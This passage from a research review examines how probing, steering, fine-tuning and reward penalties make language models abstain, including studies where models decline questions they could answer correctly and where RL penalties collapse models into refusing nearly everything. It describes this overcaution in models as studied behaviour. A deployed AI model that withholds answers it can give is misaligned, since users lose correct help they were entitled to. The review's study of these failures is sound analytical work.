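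Basu and colleagues describe this as a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action. But 45% is a detection rate at one cut-off and 0.98 is a measure of ranking, so we can't subtract one from the other. It is fairer to compare accuracies, which were 96% for the probe and 70% for the model.

Even this gap is partly an artifact. The researchers searched the model's replies for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed warnings phrased differently. A better search raised the detection rate to 73%, so the first search had overlooked warnings in about 40 of the 79 apparent misses. The probe also scored 0.96 at the first layer, before most of the model's processing. One likely reason is that physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous messages, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones came from real patient encounters. A classifier that recognised only a message's source would have an AUROC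 of about 0.83.

Basu and colleagues then tried to correct the missed hazards by changing internal signals. For one of the methods they used Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computations through a layer of named medical concepts. The others changed Qwen's hidden states. The last three rows all use the difference between the average hidden states for detected and missed hazards, at two adjacent layers and different strengths:

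| Intervention | Missed hazards corrected | Detected hazards lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling, random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference direction, strength 1 | 5 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference direction, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, difference direction, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

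The best result corrected 24% of the misses and lost 6% of the detections. There is no comparison with a random direction at that strength, but at strength 5 a random direction corrected 3 and lost 9, so the choice of direction probably did matter. These counts come from the original phrase search, so some of the "corrections" may only be changes of wording.

The direction that best reads a property may be a poor one for changing it, so a failed intervention does not prove that the model ignores the information. Sadeghi and Becker found that the best probe for truthfulness changed the models' answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of averages, at the same side effect on unrelated text. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026), a probe perfectly separated real from invented entities in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2, yet adding the difference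 of averages between the two groups made the model decline *fewer* questions about invented entities. A direction built mostly from words typical of cautious replies, and turned 15 degrees towards words typical of refusals, made it decline 60% to 73% of those questions.

Intervening on a single direction may also be too small a change to affect a model's behavior. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) tried to redirect an agent's choice of action by adding one direction to its hidden states. This worked in 3.6% of cases, as often as adding a random direction. Replacing the hidden states across the last 12 tokens of the agent's reasoning worked in 20.8%. Che and Li saw a similar contrast in their experiment with common and rare names.

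Abstention is easier to steer. When Sadeghi and Becker steered their three models towards "unknown", abstentions rose by 44, 30 and 18 percentage points on questions where the models had given inconsistent wrong answers. A random direction with the same side effect added only 7, 9 and 1 points. The models' confident errors barely changed, so steering mostly turned already unstable errors into abstentions. When the models could reach the right answer by sampling, steering produced it about as rarely as the random direction did.

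### Controls for a decisive study

No study discussed so far combines all the controls needed to show how many abstentions hide a right answer and whether an internal signal is responsible. Such a study would do the following:

1. **Train the probe without the abstained questions.** It should learn from right and wrong answers only, and then score the abstentions. In Sadeghi and Becker's data, abstentions made up 68% to 92% of the questions labelled "no correct answer". Their direction therefore mainly separates questions the model will abstain on from those it will get right.
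2. **Compare the probe with the question text.** A classifier of the same kind should get the wording, the type of question and the popularity of the subject, with the same training labels. Only the probe's advantage over this classifier, on names and question types that neither has seen, counts as information from inside the model.
3. **Measure chance.** For the probe, one can shuffle the labels within each type of question, much as *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles them among hidden states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. For the answers, one can grade each one against the right answer to another question of the same type, which shows how often a guess succeeds by luck.
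4. **Force several answers to every abstained question.** A few samples can miss an answer entirely. If the chance of a right answer is 15%, five samples will all be wrong 44% of the time. Grouping the questions by probe score and finding the share of right answers in each group would show which groups lie above the abstention threshold.
5. **Change the signal and grade the new answers.** The change should stay within the signal's natural range, with a random direction of the same size for comparison. It should also include questions on which abstaining is right, in the way that *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) steers models on both solvable and unsolvable mathematics problems. If raising the signal turns abstentions into mostly right answers, the model was over-abstaining at a threshold of 0.5, and the signal helped to cause it. If the new answers are mostly wrong, the model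 was better off abstaining.

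## Does fine-tuning a model to say "I don't know" make it withhold answers?

Steering changes how often a model abstains while the model runs, but developers can make a lasting change by fine-tuning it on questions paired with the reply "I don't know". In one experiment with Llama-3-8B, this fine-tuning removed about 21 right answers and 20 wrong ones per 100 trivia questions. It is harder to tell how many of the 21 the model still encodes, because fine-tuning also changes the answers it gives when it doesn't abstain.

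### How a question gets the label "unknown"

The method goes back to *R-Tuning* (2023), by Hanning Zhang, Shizhe Diao and colleagues. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Ask the untuned model every question in a training set.
2. Compare its answers with an answer key.
3. Where the model was right, keep the right answer as the training target. Where it was wrong, replace the target with "I don't know".
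4. Fine-tune the model on these targets.

The main version of *R-Tuning* kept the answers and added a statement of whether the model was sure, so a model trained that way can express doubt without withholding anything. The variant that replaces answers is called R-Tuning-R, and the follow-up studies below build on it.

The original method had the model answer each question once. In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) sampled ten answers to each question and labelled the question unknown if the share of correct answers fell below a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and we ask a model ten times for the capital of Australia. It answers "Canberra" four times, "Sydney" three times, "Melbourne" twice and "Perth" once. Four out of ten is below the threshold, so the training target becomes "I don't know". But "Canberra" was the model's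 most frequent answer, so we could have found the right answer without an answer key by picking the most frequent one.

Whether an "I don't know" label is a mistake depends on the abstention threshold. Suppose a right answer earns one point and abstaining earns none. A model that is right 40% of the time should answer if a wrong answer loses a third of a point, but not if it loses a full point. Whoever prepares the fine-tuning data therefore sets a threshold, perhaps without knowing how harmful errors will be in use.

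Chance adds further labeling errors. A question that the model answers correctly 60% of the time will still get the label "unknown" about 17% of the time if the label is given for four or fewer right answers in ten samples, and 40% of the time if it depends on a single sample. Training also treats a question with four right answers out of ten exactly like one with none.

### The mix of examples

Labelling errors go in both directions, so they don't necessarily make a model abstain too often, but the mix of training examples can. Zhu and colleagues used four "I don't know" targets for every real answer, although Llama-3-8B's results on the TriviaQA training questions were almost evenly split between those above 0.5 and those below.

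Suppose that for one type of question, 75 out of 100 examples are known and 25 are unknown. Making unknown examples four times as common relative to known ones changes the ratio of known to unknown to 75 to 100. Most targets for this type of question are then "I don't know", and a model that learned these frequencies would abstain under greedy decoding. If the natural mix across all questions is even, training on one known example for every four unknown ones raises the break-even point, where answers and "I don't know" are equally common targets, from 50% known to 80%.

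An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, varied the share of real answers in the training set while keeping its size at 20,000 examples. As that share rose, the tuned models gave more right answers and more wrong ones. An and colleagues suggest that this kind of training cannot eliminate both over-abstention and false answers.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

Zhu and colleagues blame over-abstention on two conflicts in the training data. One, which they call *static conflict*, occurs when questions with similar hidden states get opposite labels. For each unknown question, they found the known question with the most similar hidden state and counted how often the cosine similarity exceeded a cut-off such as 0.97. This happened often enough in several combinations of models and datasets to suggest that the labels conflict.

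A model might represent questions about the birth years of two minor footballers in nearly the same way, even if the questions are worded differently, yet encode only one of the answers. Fine-tuning then pushes it towards answering one question and declining the other, with little in the hidden states to tell them apart.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a small change in the hidden state can change the model's top answer, while its certainty changes more gradually. They therefore keep only the known questions on which the model was most certain and the unknown ones on which it was least certain. This separates the two groups, but it also removes confident errors from the training data, such as "Chicago" for Barack Obama's birthplace, so the tuned model gets little training in declining those questions.

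### Labels that go out of date

In a *dynamic conflict*, a model becomes able to answer a question during training, but its training target for that question is still "I don't know". To test for this, Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,000 questions it already answered correctly with near certainty, then retested it on the full set. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the probability of the right option rose for 69% of the questions where it had been below 0.5.

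That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. It includes any increase, even one from 0.10 to 0.11, and Zhu and colleagues do not report how many questions crossed the threshold. Among questions that started at 0.5 or above, the probability rose for only 13%. Training that only made the model's probabilities less extreme would produce the same pattern.

On TriviaQA, where correctness is the share of right answers in ten samples, only 12% of the weak questions improved. This rose to 22.5% with 8,000 training questions. The model already knew the answers to the training questions, so it could not have learned the missing facts from them. At most, it got better at producing facts it had stored.

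The full method, CRaFT, discards weak questions that improved in this trial run and then selects the rest by certainty. The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on TriviaQA. The last two columns give the score per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses one point or three:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned, ordinary prompt | 66.8 | 33.2 | 0 | 33.6 | −32.8 |
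| Untuned, prompt allows "I don't know" | 53.9 | 20.8 | 25.3 | 33.1 | −8.5 |
| Tuned on real answers only | 55.0 | 38.1 | 6.9 | 16.9 | −59.3 |
| Tuned with labels based on correctness | 45.4 | 13.2 | 41.4 | 32.2 | 5.8 |
| Tuned with CRaFT | 43.5 | 10.9 | 45.6 | 32.6 | 10.8 |

Zhu and colleagues present CRaFT as a remedy for over-abstention, but here it abstains more often and gives fewer right answers than the method it is meant to improve. The difference is larger on MMLU, where it gives 10.6 fewer right answers and 12 fewer wrong ones per 100 questions.

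CRaFT comes out ahead because of how Zhu and colleagues measure success. If the untuned model gets a share $P_c$ of the questions right and $P_w$ wrong, and the tuned model gets $P'_c$ right and $P'_w$ wrong, their score works out as

$$\text{THS} = P'_c - P'_w \cdot \frac{P_c}{P_w}$$

This is an ordinary penalty for errors, with $\lambda = P_c/P_w$. When the untuned model answers everything, the abstention threshold $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ equals its accuracy, $P_c$. Llama-3-8B should therefore abstain on any TriviaQA question it has less than a 66.8% chance of getting right, and a more accurate model would have a higher threshold. If a wrong answer loses only one point, neither kind of abstention training improves on letting the untuned model answer everything.

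### Letting hidden states choose the labels

An and colleagues use a probe to decide which questions to train on and how to label them. Their method, GeoDe, has four steps:

1. Let the untuned model answer 10,000 TriviaQA questions, and train a linear probe to predict from the hidden state at the last token of each question whether the answer was right.
2. Apply the probe to the remaining questions, about 78,000, and measure how far each hidden state $h$ lies from the boundary between predicted right and predicted wrong:

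$$d(h) = \frac{|w \cdot h + b|}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

3. Keep the 25% of questions that lie farthest from the boundary.
4. Use the right answer as the target for questions on the "right" side, use "I don't know" for those on the other side, and fine-tune the model.

Among the 10% of questions nearest the boundary, the probe's AUROC was below 0.6, so it barely distinguished the questions the model would get right from those it would get wrong. An and colleagues call this region the *gray zone*. A question like the one about Canberra would probably fall there and be dropped from the training data. Dropping such questions avoids doubtful labels, but it also leaves the model without examples near the point where the choice between answering and abstaining is hardest.

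They compared GeoDe with tuning on labels from the model's graded answers. Their answer score combines the share of originally correct questions that the tuned model still gets right with the share of its attempted answers that are right. The abstention score does the same for abstentions on questions the model originally got wrong. The results for Llama-3-8B, out of 100, are:

| Test | Answer score, graded labels | Answer score, GeoDe | Abstention score, graded labels | Abstention score, GeoDe |
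|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3 | 80.9 | 71.6 | 73.7 |
| Search-engine questions (NQ) | 47.0 | 54.0 | 78.1 | 78.4 |
| Science exams (SciQ) | 69.9 | 81.9 | 58.2 | 58.5 |
| SimpleQA | 14.6 | 18.4 | 96.1 | 94.8 |

Setting aside Qwen3-8B, GeoDe raised the answer score in every test and barely changed the abstention score outside TriviaQA. With Qwen3-8B, the gains were mostly smaller, and the answer score on science exams fell from 86.5 to 81.8.

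An and colleagues do not report how often the tuned models declined questions that the untuned model had answered correctly. For Llama on TriviaQA, we can estimate this rate from the two scores and the untuned model's accuracy of 65.6%. If the tuned models never answered such questions wrongly, the model tuned with graded labels declined about 34% of them and the model tuned with GeoDe about 29%. Any wrong answers would lower these estimates. GeoDe therefore seems to reduce withholding modestly compared with graded labels.

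Part of GeoDe's benefit comes from discarding ambiguous questions, which doesn't require hidden states. An and colleagues also tried keeping only questions whose ten sampled answers were all right or all wrong. For Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, the combined score was 75.0 with ordinary graded labels, 76.2 with this filter and 77.6 with GeoDe. The filter achieved nearly half the gain, and it did about as well on the search-engine questions.

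The benefit also disappeared when the model received a document containing the answer. The untuned model then answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 61.0% after tuning on graded labels and 51.5% after GeoDe. Compared with graded labels, GeoDe gave 9.5 fewer right answers per 100 questions but only 2.6 fewer wrong ones. It would therefore score higher only if a wrong answer lost more than about 3.7 times as many points as a right answer earned. A version of GeoDe that uses the hidden state after the model's answer reached 55.8%, still below the simpler graded-label method.

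### Declining questions about Minecraft

*DECLINECRAFT* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested three publicly released models that other researchers had trained to abstain. The test has 700 questions about the video game Minecraft that were answerable from the game's wiki as of March 2025, and 300 about features that appeared in the wiki later. Each model received five passages from the March 2025 version and could also use its own knowledge.

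Two of the three models are versions of Trust-Align, which was trained on pairs of better and worse replies to answer only from supplied documents. The third, Abstain-R1, was trained by reinforcement learning to say "I don't know" and state what information is missing. All three started from Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and none was trained with R-Tuning.

Tuning raised the share of unanswerable questions that Trust-Align 3B declined from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model also declined more than half of the answerable ones. The 7-billion-parameter version behaved similarly. To see what they gave up, we can compare them with the untuned models on the same questions:

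| | Trust-Align 3B | Trust-Align 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions declined | 395 of 700 | 401 of 700 |
| Untuned model's accuracy on those | 43.2% | 52.4% |
| Untuned model's accuracy on the rest | ≈56.7% | ≈65.3% |
| Tuned model's accuracy on the questions it attempted | 52.2% | 57.4% |

The untuned models' accuracy was about 13 points lower on the questions that the tuned models declined than on the questions that the tuned models attempted. The gap looks smaller when compared with the untuned models' overall accuracies, 49.1% and 57.9%, because those averages include the declined questions. The models tuned with Trust-Align therefore chose which questions to decline better than random selection would, but they also declined many that the untuned models could answer correctly.

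These accuracies only approximate the correctness probabilities we need. Three language models graded each answer 1, 0.5 or 0, and Thakur and colleagues averaged the grades, counting an abstention as 0. The untuned models' figures therefore include some partial credit, and the graders' averages differed by up to 12 points. If we still treat the figures as probabilities and set the threshold at 0.5, the smaller model was right to abstain on the questions it declined, taken together, and the larger one was narrowly wrong.

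Trust-Align's low number of attempts may be due more to the rule it learned in training than to a poor estimate of its own knowledge. In a separate test, Thakur and colleagues gave six untuned models a single passage and told them to answer only from it. The models declined 33% to 78% of answerable questions, compared with 5% to 19% when they could use their own knowledge. Trust-Align was trained to follow a similar restriction, and it may have kept doing so even though the prompt was less restrictive.

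Abstain-R1 lost much less accuracy. It declined 87.7% of the unanswerable questions and still attempted 73.1% of the answerable ones. Its accuracy over all answerable questions was 44.9%, compared with 49.1% for the untuned model. If both models were equally accurate on the answerable questions that Abstain-R1 attempted, the untuned model would have scored only about 16% on the answerable questions that Abstain-R1 declined.

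Much of this change came from the prompt, because Thakur and colleagues ran Abstain-R1 with the template from its training. With that template, even the untuned model declined 75.7% of unanswerable questions, up from 35.7%, and attempted 75.9% of answerable ones. Training raised the share of unanswerable questions declined by 12 points and lowered the share of answerable questions attempted by about 3 points. The template may also have improved the answers, in which case the 16% is too low.

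Since the models were given retrieved passages, some abstentions may reflect a failure to read rather than a failure to recall. Thakur and colleagues cite a response in which Gemini 2.5 Flash said its context did not reveal which mob scares cave spiders, even though the answer, armadillos, was in the first passage it received.

### Withheld or lost?

After tuning, a model may no longer be able to give an answer it gave before. On the questions it attempted, Trust-Align 7B scored about 8 points lower than its untuned version did on the same questions, and the 3B version scored about 4.5 points lower. Thakur and colleagues describe the tuned models as about as accurate as the untuned ones on attempted questions, but they compare different sets of questions.

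Zhu and colleagues also tuned a model only on real answers. That model rarely abstained, but its accuracy on TriviaQA fell from 66.8% to 55.0%, and it gave more wrong answers than before. So fine-tuning can make a model less accurate without teaching it to abstain.

This greatly affects the estimate of how many right answers the abstentions hide. The model tuned with labels based on correctness abstained on 41.4% of questions. If we assume it could still answer everything that the untuned model could, the formula of Pan and colleagues gives

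$$\frac{66.8 - 45.4}{41.4} \approx 52\%$$

as its accuracy on those questions if forced to answer. If we instead use the model tuned only on real answers as the baseline, the estimate is (55.0 − 45.4)/41.4, or about 23%. At a threshold of 0.5, the first figure would make the abstentions slightly too frequent on average, and the second would make them largely appropriate.

Blocking "I don't know" in the tuned model and grading what it writes instead would show which estimate is closer. Yue and Vance did this with models trained by reinforcement learning and found that most runs had left the answers intact, but those results may not carry over to fine-tuning on fixed targets. For questions the model still gets wrong, probing it on the same questions before and after tuning would help show whether it still encodes the answers. An and colleagues probed the untuned model to select training data.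 If the forced answer was wrong but a probe that compares candidate answers still ranked the right one first after tuning, the model would have kept the information but lost the ability to produce it.

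## Why do penalties for wrong answers lead models to abstain on questions they can solve?

Fine-tuning gives a model a fixed target for each question, and an "I don't know" target can be wrong or go out of date. Reinforcement learning instead assigns a reward to each kind of reply. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argued in 2025 that models guess because training and tests give a wrong answer the same score as no answer. They recommended penalizing errors and stating the penalty in the prompt. But stating the penalty has had little effect on existing models. *Honesty over Accuracy* reports that eleven leading models almost never abstained on grade-school math problems, even when the prompt set the penalty for a wrong answer at 100 points.

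Some developers have therefore put the penalty into the training reward, with +1 for a right answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. A model that chose the best reply to every question would then answer only when its chance of being right exceeded λ/(1 + λ). But training changes weights that all questions share, in many small steps, which can produce a model that abstains on almost everything.

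### How training uses the reward

Most of the experiments below use a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), or a close variant. For each question, the model writes a group of $G$ replies. Each reply gets an *advantage*, which compares its reward $r_i$ with the group's average $\bar r$:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

Here $s$ is the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, though some versions don't divide by it. Training makes replies with a positive advantage more probable and replies with a negative one less probable.

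Suppose λ is 4.5, and a group of eight replies contains two right answers, two wrong ones and four abstentions. The average reward is (2 − 9)/8, or about −0.9, so the abstentions are above average with a reward of zero. Without the division, the two right answers are each 1.875 points above average and the two wrong ones are each 3.625 below, so the overall effect favors abstaining over answering. This is the intended result, because the model was right on only half of its attempts, below the threshold of 0.82.

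Training usually includes a second term, which I will call the anchor, that penalizes the model for moving away from the reply probabilities it started with. The penalty is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new probabilities are from the original ones, multiplied by a small number β. Developers rely on the anchor to keep a model from drifting into odd behavior.

### How hard questions can silence easy ones

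Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show how these two forces can fail together. They reduce the choice between answering and abstaining to a single number $v$, and the model answers with probability $\sigma(v)$. If its correctness probability is $p$, answering earns $m = p(1+\lambda) - \lambda$ on average. The combined push on $v$ is then

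$$\sigma(v)\,\big(1-\sigma(v)\big)\,\big[\,m - \beta\,(v - v_0)\,\big]$$

where $v_0$ is the value of $v$ in the original model. The term with $m$ comes from the reward, and the term with β comes from the anchor.

Consider a training set in which half the questions are easy, with a correctness probability of 0.9, and half are hard, with 0.2. With λ = 4.5, answering an easy question earns 0.45 on average and answering a hard one loses 3.4. The collapse then proceeds as follows:

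1. The model starts out answering 88% of all questions, easy and hard alike, so $v$ is about 2 for both.
2. If $v$ is a tendency that all questions share, training pushes it by the average of +0.45 and −3.4, which is about −1.5. The model answers fewer hard questions, as it should, but also fewer easy ones.
3. As answers become rare, the factor $\sigma(v)(1-\sigma(v))$ shrinks. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand. The reward could still teach the model to answer the easy questions, but that lesson now arrives at a tiny fraction of its original strength.
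4. The same factor multiplies the anchor. The pull back towards the original model fades just as the reward does, and $v$ stays low.

The anchor is also too weak to prevent this. Going from answering 88% of the time to never answering has a KL divergence of ln(1/0.12), or about 2.1. With β = 0.01, a typical value, the penalty is 0.02 points per question, while the model gains about 1.3 points by no longer answering.

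A model that answered only the easy questions would earn an average reward of +0.225 per question. A developer who saw the average reward rise from −1.3 towards zero might conclude that training was going well, even though the reward would still be below that level.

The collapse depends on three conditions. First, the average probability of a correct answer in training must be below the threshold, so that answering everything loses points on average. Second, the questions must share a tendency to answer that the model can adjust only within limits. Third, the model must be able to choose to abstain during training. If every question had its own independent $v$, the penalty would work as intended, and the model would learn to answer the easy questions and abstain on the hard ones.

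In principle, the collapse isn't permanent. Che and colleagues' simplified model keeps learning, very slowly, to separate easy questions from hard ones, and eventually answers the easy ones again. The time this takes grows exponentially with how sharply the model has to separate them. In one of their simulations, the best policy would have answered 47% of the questions, but after 10,000 steps the model trained with penalties still answered none under greedy decoding.

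The proof covers this simplified model and some extensions of it. It doesn't cover ordinary language models, which use the same weights to decide whether to answer and to produce the answer. Experiments would have to show whether those models collapse in this way.

### The penalty can lose its size

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the effect of the penalty's size once answers are so rare that a group of eight replies contains at most one. If that answer is right, its reward of 1 is 0.875 above the group's average, and the standard deviation is 0.33, so its advantage is 2.65. If it is wrong, its reward of −4.5 is 3.94 below the average and the standard deviation is 1.49, so its advantage is −2.65. In a group of $G$ replies, a single answer has an advantage of $\pm\sqrt{G-1}$.

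A wrong answer therefore counts as much as a right one, as if λ were 1, and the threshold for answering that training follows drops from 0.82 to 0.5. Training then pushes the model to answer a question it has a 0.6 probability of getting right, even though answering it loses 1.2 points on average. As a result, the model gives false answers where the developer wanted it to abstain.

The division could also stop a collapse before it is complete. The average correctness probability in the example is 0.55, below 0.82 but above 0.5, so the shared push should reverse once a group rarely contains more than one answer, and the model would keep answering occasionally. With harder training questions, averaging below 0.5, the push would stay negative until the model stopped answering. Che and colleagues also show that a common shortcut, discarding groups in which every reply earned the same reward,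 doesn't prevent the collapse, since the model moves just as far towards abstaining per reply generated.

### Solvable questions that fall silent

Che and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters on short factual questions. They updated all the weights and used a variant of GRPO without the division, so the shift in the threshold could not have caused the result. Each reply had to begin with one of two tokens, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could read the exact probability that the model would answer.

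The training set mixed questions the model usually got right with questions it usually got wrong, in proportions that made answering everything a losing strategy. Another 500 questions that the model usually got right were kept out of training for testing. In all three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the median probability of answering these fell from 1.000 to below 0.01 within ten training steps. After 8,000 steps it was at most 0.00002.

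The model could still answer most of the questions it abstained on. Che and colleagues made it answer each question 256 times at several points in training, and between 94% and 97% of the answers were right. This was enough to show with 95% confidence that the probability of a correct answer was above the abstention threshold for 432 to 461 of the 500 questions, depending on the run. Abstaining on these questions lost reward, so it was over-abstention in the strict sense.

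They also tested the cause by repeating each run with the same random draws and the anchor in place, but without the reward signal from the hard questions. The median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000, so the penalties on hard questions had caused the models to abstain on easy ones. At the end of the collapsed runs, the reward's gradient (the size and direction of its push on the weights) measured zero and the anchor's was below $2 \times 10^{-10}$, while the reward's gradient in the comparison run was 108.

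Unlike the smaller model, the larger one was over-abstaining before any training with penalties. It answered only 51% of the questions it was able to answer when it had the option of refusing, compared with 91% without the option. Its answer probability then collapsed within ten steps, as the smaller model's did, and stayed near 0.0001 for roughly 6,000 steps before it began to answer again. By the end, the median answer probability was back at 1.0, though the mean was only 0.65. Most of the other training runs in this section lasted between 20 and a few hundred steps, far too short to see such a recovery. The 7-billion-parameter result comes from a single run.

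The set-up favored a clean collapse. Che and colleagues chose the mix of questions to meet their first condition, and the model could abstain by using a designated refusal token. Abstaining is less simple in ordinary use, where a model can write "I don't know" in many ways and at any point in its reply.

### Grade-school math at four times the critical penalty

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, saw a similar collapse without a special refusal token. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K word problems, using a prompt that asked for a final line with either a number or "I don't know". They also used GRPO without the division.

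Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. Answering every problem breaks even if the threshold equals that accuracy, so the critical penalty is 0.701/0.299, or about 2.34. The researchers trained the model for 100 steps at several multiples of this penalty, then tested it on 500 new problems. Before training, it had abstained on 2% of those problems.

| Multiple of the critical penalty | λ | Threshold | Abstained after training |
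|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (two runs) | 0.59 | 0.37 | 1% and 3% |
| 0.8 | 1.88 | 0.65 | 3% |
| 1.25 | 2.93 | 0.75 | 6% |
| 4 (two runs) | 9.38 | 0.90 | at least 99% in both |

At the highest penalty, the model abstained on every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training. At that penalty, an answer with correctness probability $p$ earns $10.38p - 9.38$ points on average. Abstaining on such a problem therefore gives up about 0.48 points if the model is right 95% of the time, and a full point if it is always right.

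Eight right answers out of eight don't prove that a particular problem is above the 0.90 threshold, since a problem the model gets right 80% of the time would produce the same result about one time in six. But the model abstained on all of these problems, and it would be surprising if none of them were above 0.90. The 256 forced answers per question in Che and colleagues' experiment establish the same point more firmly.

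Abstaining on every problem was better than answering every problem, which would have lost 2.1 points per problem at the model's original accuracy. In the two runs at the highest penalty, accuracy on attempted training problems rose to 0.80 and 0.77, but this was still too low to break even. The model improved its reward by abstaining on everything, though it could have scored higher by answering only the problems it was most likely to get right.

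The run at 1.25 times the critical penalty also started below its threshold, with an accuracy of 0.70 against 0.75, but it did not collapse. Its accuracy on attempted problems passed 0.75 within 40 steps, while it was still answering most of them. Skipping hard problems could explain part of this rise, but accuracy rose by a similar amount at the lowest penalty, where the model skipped almost nothing. Bottman and Oblomkov describe this as a race between the model's answers improving and the model ceasing to answer.

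In that run, the abstentions were also fairly well placed, since the model abstained on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts and on 1% of the rest.

### Evidence from false verdicts

The other experiments by Bottman and Oblomkov concern a different reply that earns a reward without effort. In one, a model reads some facts and rules and decides whether a goal follows from them. It earns a fixed amount $b$ for claiming that the goal follows, even without a proof. If it says that the goal doesn't follow, it earns a larger amount $r$, but only if a program accepts its supporting list of everything that does follow. The unproved claim is similar to "I don't know" because both earn a known amount whatever the truth is. With a success rate $p$, the honest reply earns more on average when $pr > b$, and adding λ to all the rewards turns the abstention rule into the same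 comparison.

These experiments test the idea of a race directly. The researchers ran the training with either the checking program or a lottery, which rewarded honest replies at random at the model's original success rate. At the start, both gave the same average reward. With $pr/b$ at 0.95, just below break-even, the share of honest replies fell at first in all four runs with the checker, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. In all four runs with the lottery, it collapsed to about 1% or less. Since the lottery didn't reward getting better, improvement must have made the difference. Bottman and Oblomkov didn't run a lottery for abstention.

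They also measured how much training on one question affects another, an effect the collapse argument depends on. Before reinforcement learning, an update on problems where the goal follows moved the model's verdict on the opposite kind about as much as an update on that kind did, with a ratio of 1.03. In a similar experiment with computer programs, they trained a model only on programs with bugs. Within 30 steps, the share of correct programs it called correct fell from 80% to zero. So real models do have a shared tendency of this kind, at least for verdicts.

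Models that have collapsed in this way still distinguish goals that follow from goals that don't, but the threshold at which they act on that distinction has moved. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a linear probe before reinforcement learning to tell whether the goal follows, then applied it unchanged to ten collapsed models. It still separated the two kinds of problem well, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But its scores had shifted so far that, at the original cut-off, it classified 55% to 98% of the goals that don't follow as derivable, just as the models now did.

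This result concerns false verdicts on logic problems, not abstention. A model that has collapsed into answering "I don't know" may or may not keep its correctness signal in the same way. The corresponding test would apply a correctness direction found before training to the trained model.

### When penalties work

Penalties often produce the selective abstention they are meant to. *Honesty over Accuracy* trained Qwen3-1.7B on puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie, and varied only the penalty. It calls the method Reinforced Hesitation. Two-thirds of the puzzles were easy and one-third hard:

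| Penalty λ | Threshold | Abstained on easy puzzles | Abstained on hard puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | near 0% | near 0% |
| 1, 2 and 5 | 0.50 to 0.83 | 5–15% | 60–95% |
| 10 | 0.91 | 97% at step 80, then 10% by step 300 | above 95% |
| 20 | 0.95 | practically all | practically all |

The model trained without a penalty ended up solving 84% of the puzzles. The three penalties that worked smoothly all have thresholds at or below that figure. The threshold is somewhat higher at λ = 10, where the model nearly stopped answering before it recovered, and higher still at λ = 20, where it did not recover. These results fit Che and colleagues' first condition, although accuracy was presumably lower than 84% early in training, before the model had learned to solve the puzzles.

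*Honesty over Accuracy* also scored each trained model under the other penalties. At λ = 20, where a wrong answer loses 20 points, the model trained at λ = 10 earned 0.56 points per puzzle, while a model that always abstains earns zero. So the same base model could learn a much better policy for the harshest penalty, but training under that penalty collapsed instead of reaching it.

The second test used Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics. Here are the results per 100 problems, with the score under two penalties:

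| Penalty in training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88.6 | 11.4 | ≈0 | 77.2 | −25.4 |
| 1 | 87.6 | 6.3 | ≈6 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| 10 | 62.9 | 2.8 | 34.4 | 60.1 | 35.4 |

Under each penalty, the model trained with that penalty did best. The model trained at λ = 10 gave about 26 fewer right answers than the one trained without a penalty, which suggests that it could have solved about three-quarters of the 34 problems it declined. That success rate is below its threshold of 0.91, so declining them was right on average, but under a penalty of 1 declining them would be serious over-abstention.

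For models that reason at length, a single abstention may only mean that one attempt failed. *Honesty over Accuracy* took the puzzle model trained at λ = 1 and asked the same question again whenever it abstained, which raised its accuracy from 77.5% to 92.5%. Since fewer than 2% of its first replies were wrong, it must have abstained on a little over 20% of the puzzles at first, and repeated attempts turned roughly 70% of those abstentions into right answers. The 92.5% is not the model's accuracy when forced to answer, because it could still abstain on each attempt.

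Another success is TruthRL, which Wei, Yang and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses GRPO with λ = 1 and, according to later papers, reduces false answers without making the model abstain on everything. Che and colleagues see no conflict with their argument, because with λ = 1 the threshold is 0.5 and dividing by the standard deviation doesn't change it. They also think the model's average accuracy on the training questions was plausibly above 0.5, especially if it could read retrieved documents, but they didn't measure it.

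Even λ = 1 may be too harsh for difficult material. Che and colleagues cite results from a hard factual test on which at least 33 leading models of 2025 lost more points for wrong answers than they gained for right ones. Training on questions that difficult would initially push models towards abstaining. Making the questions easier at first, or the penalty smaller, should weaken that push.

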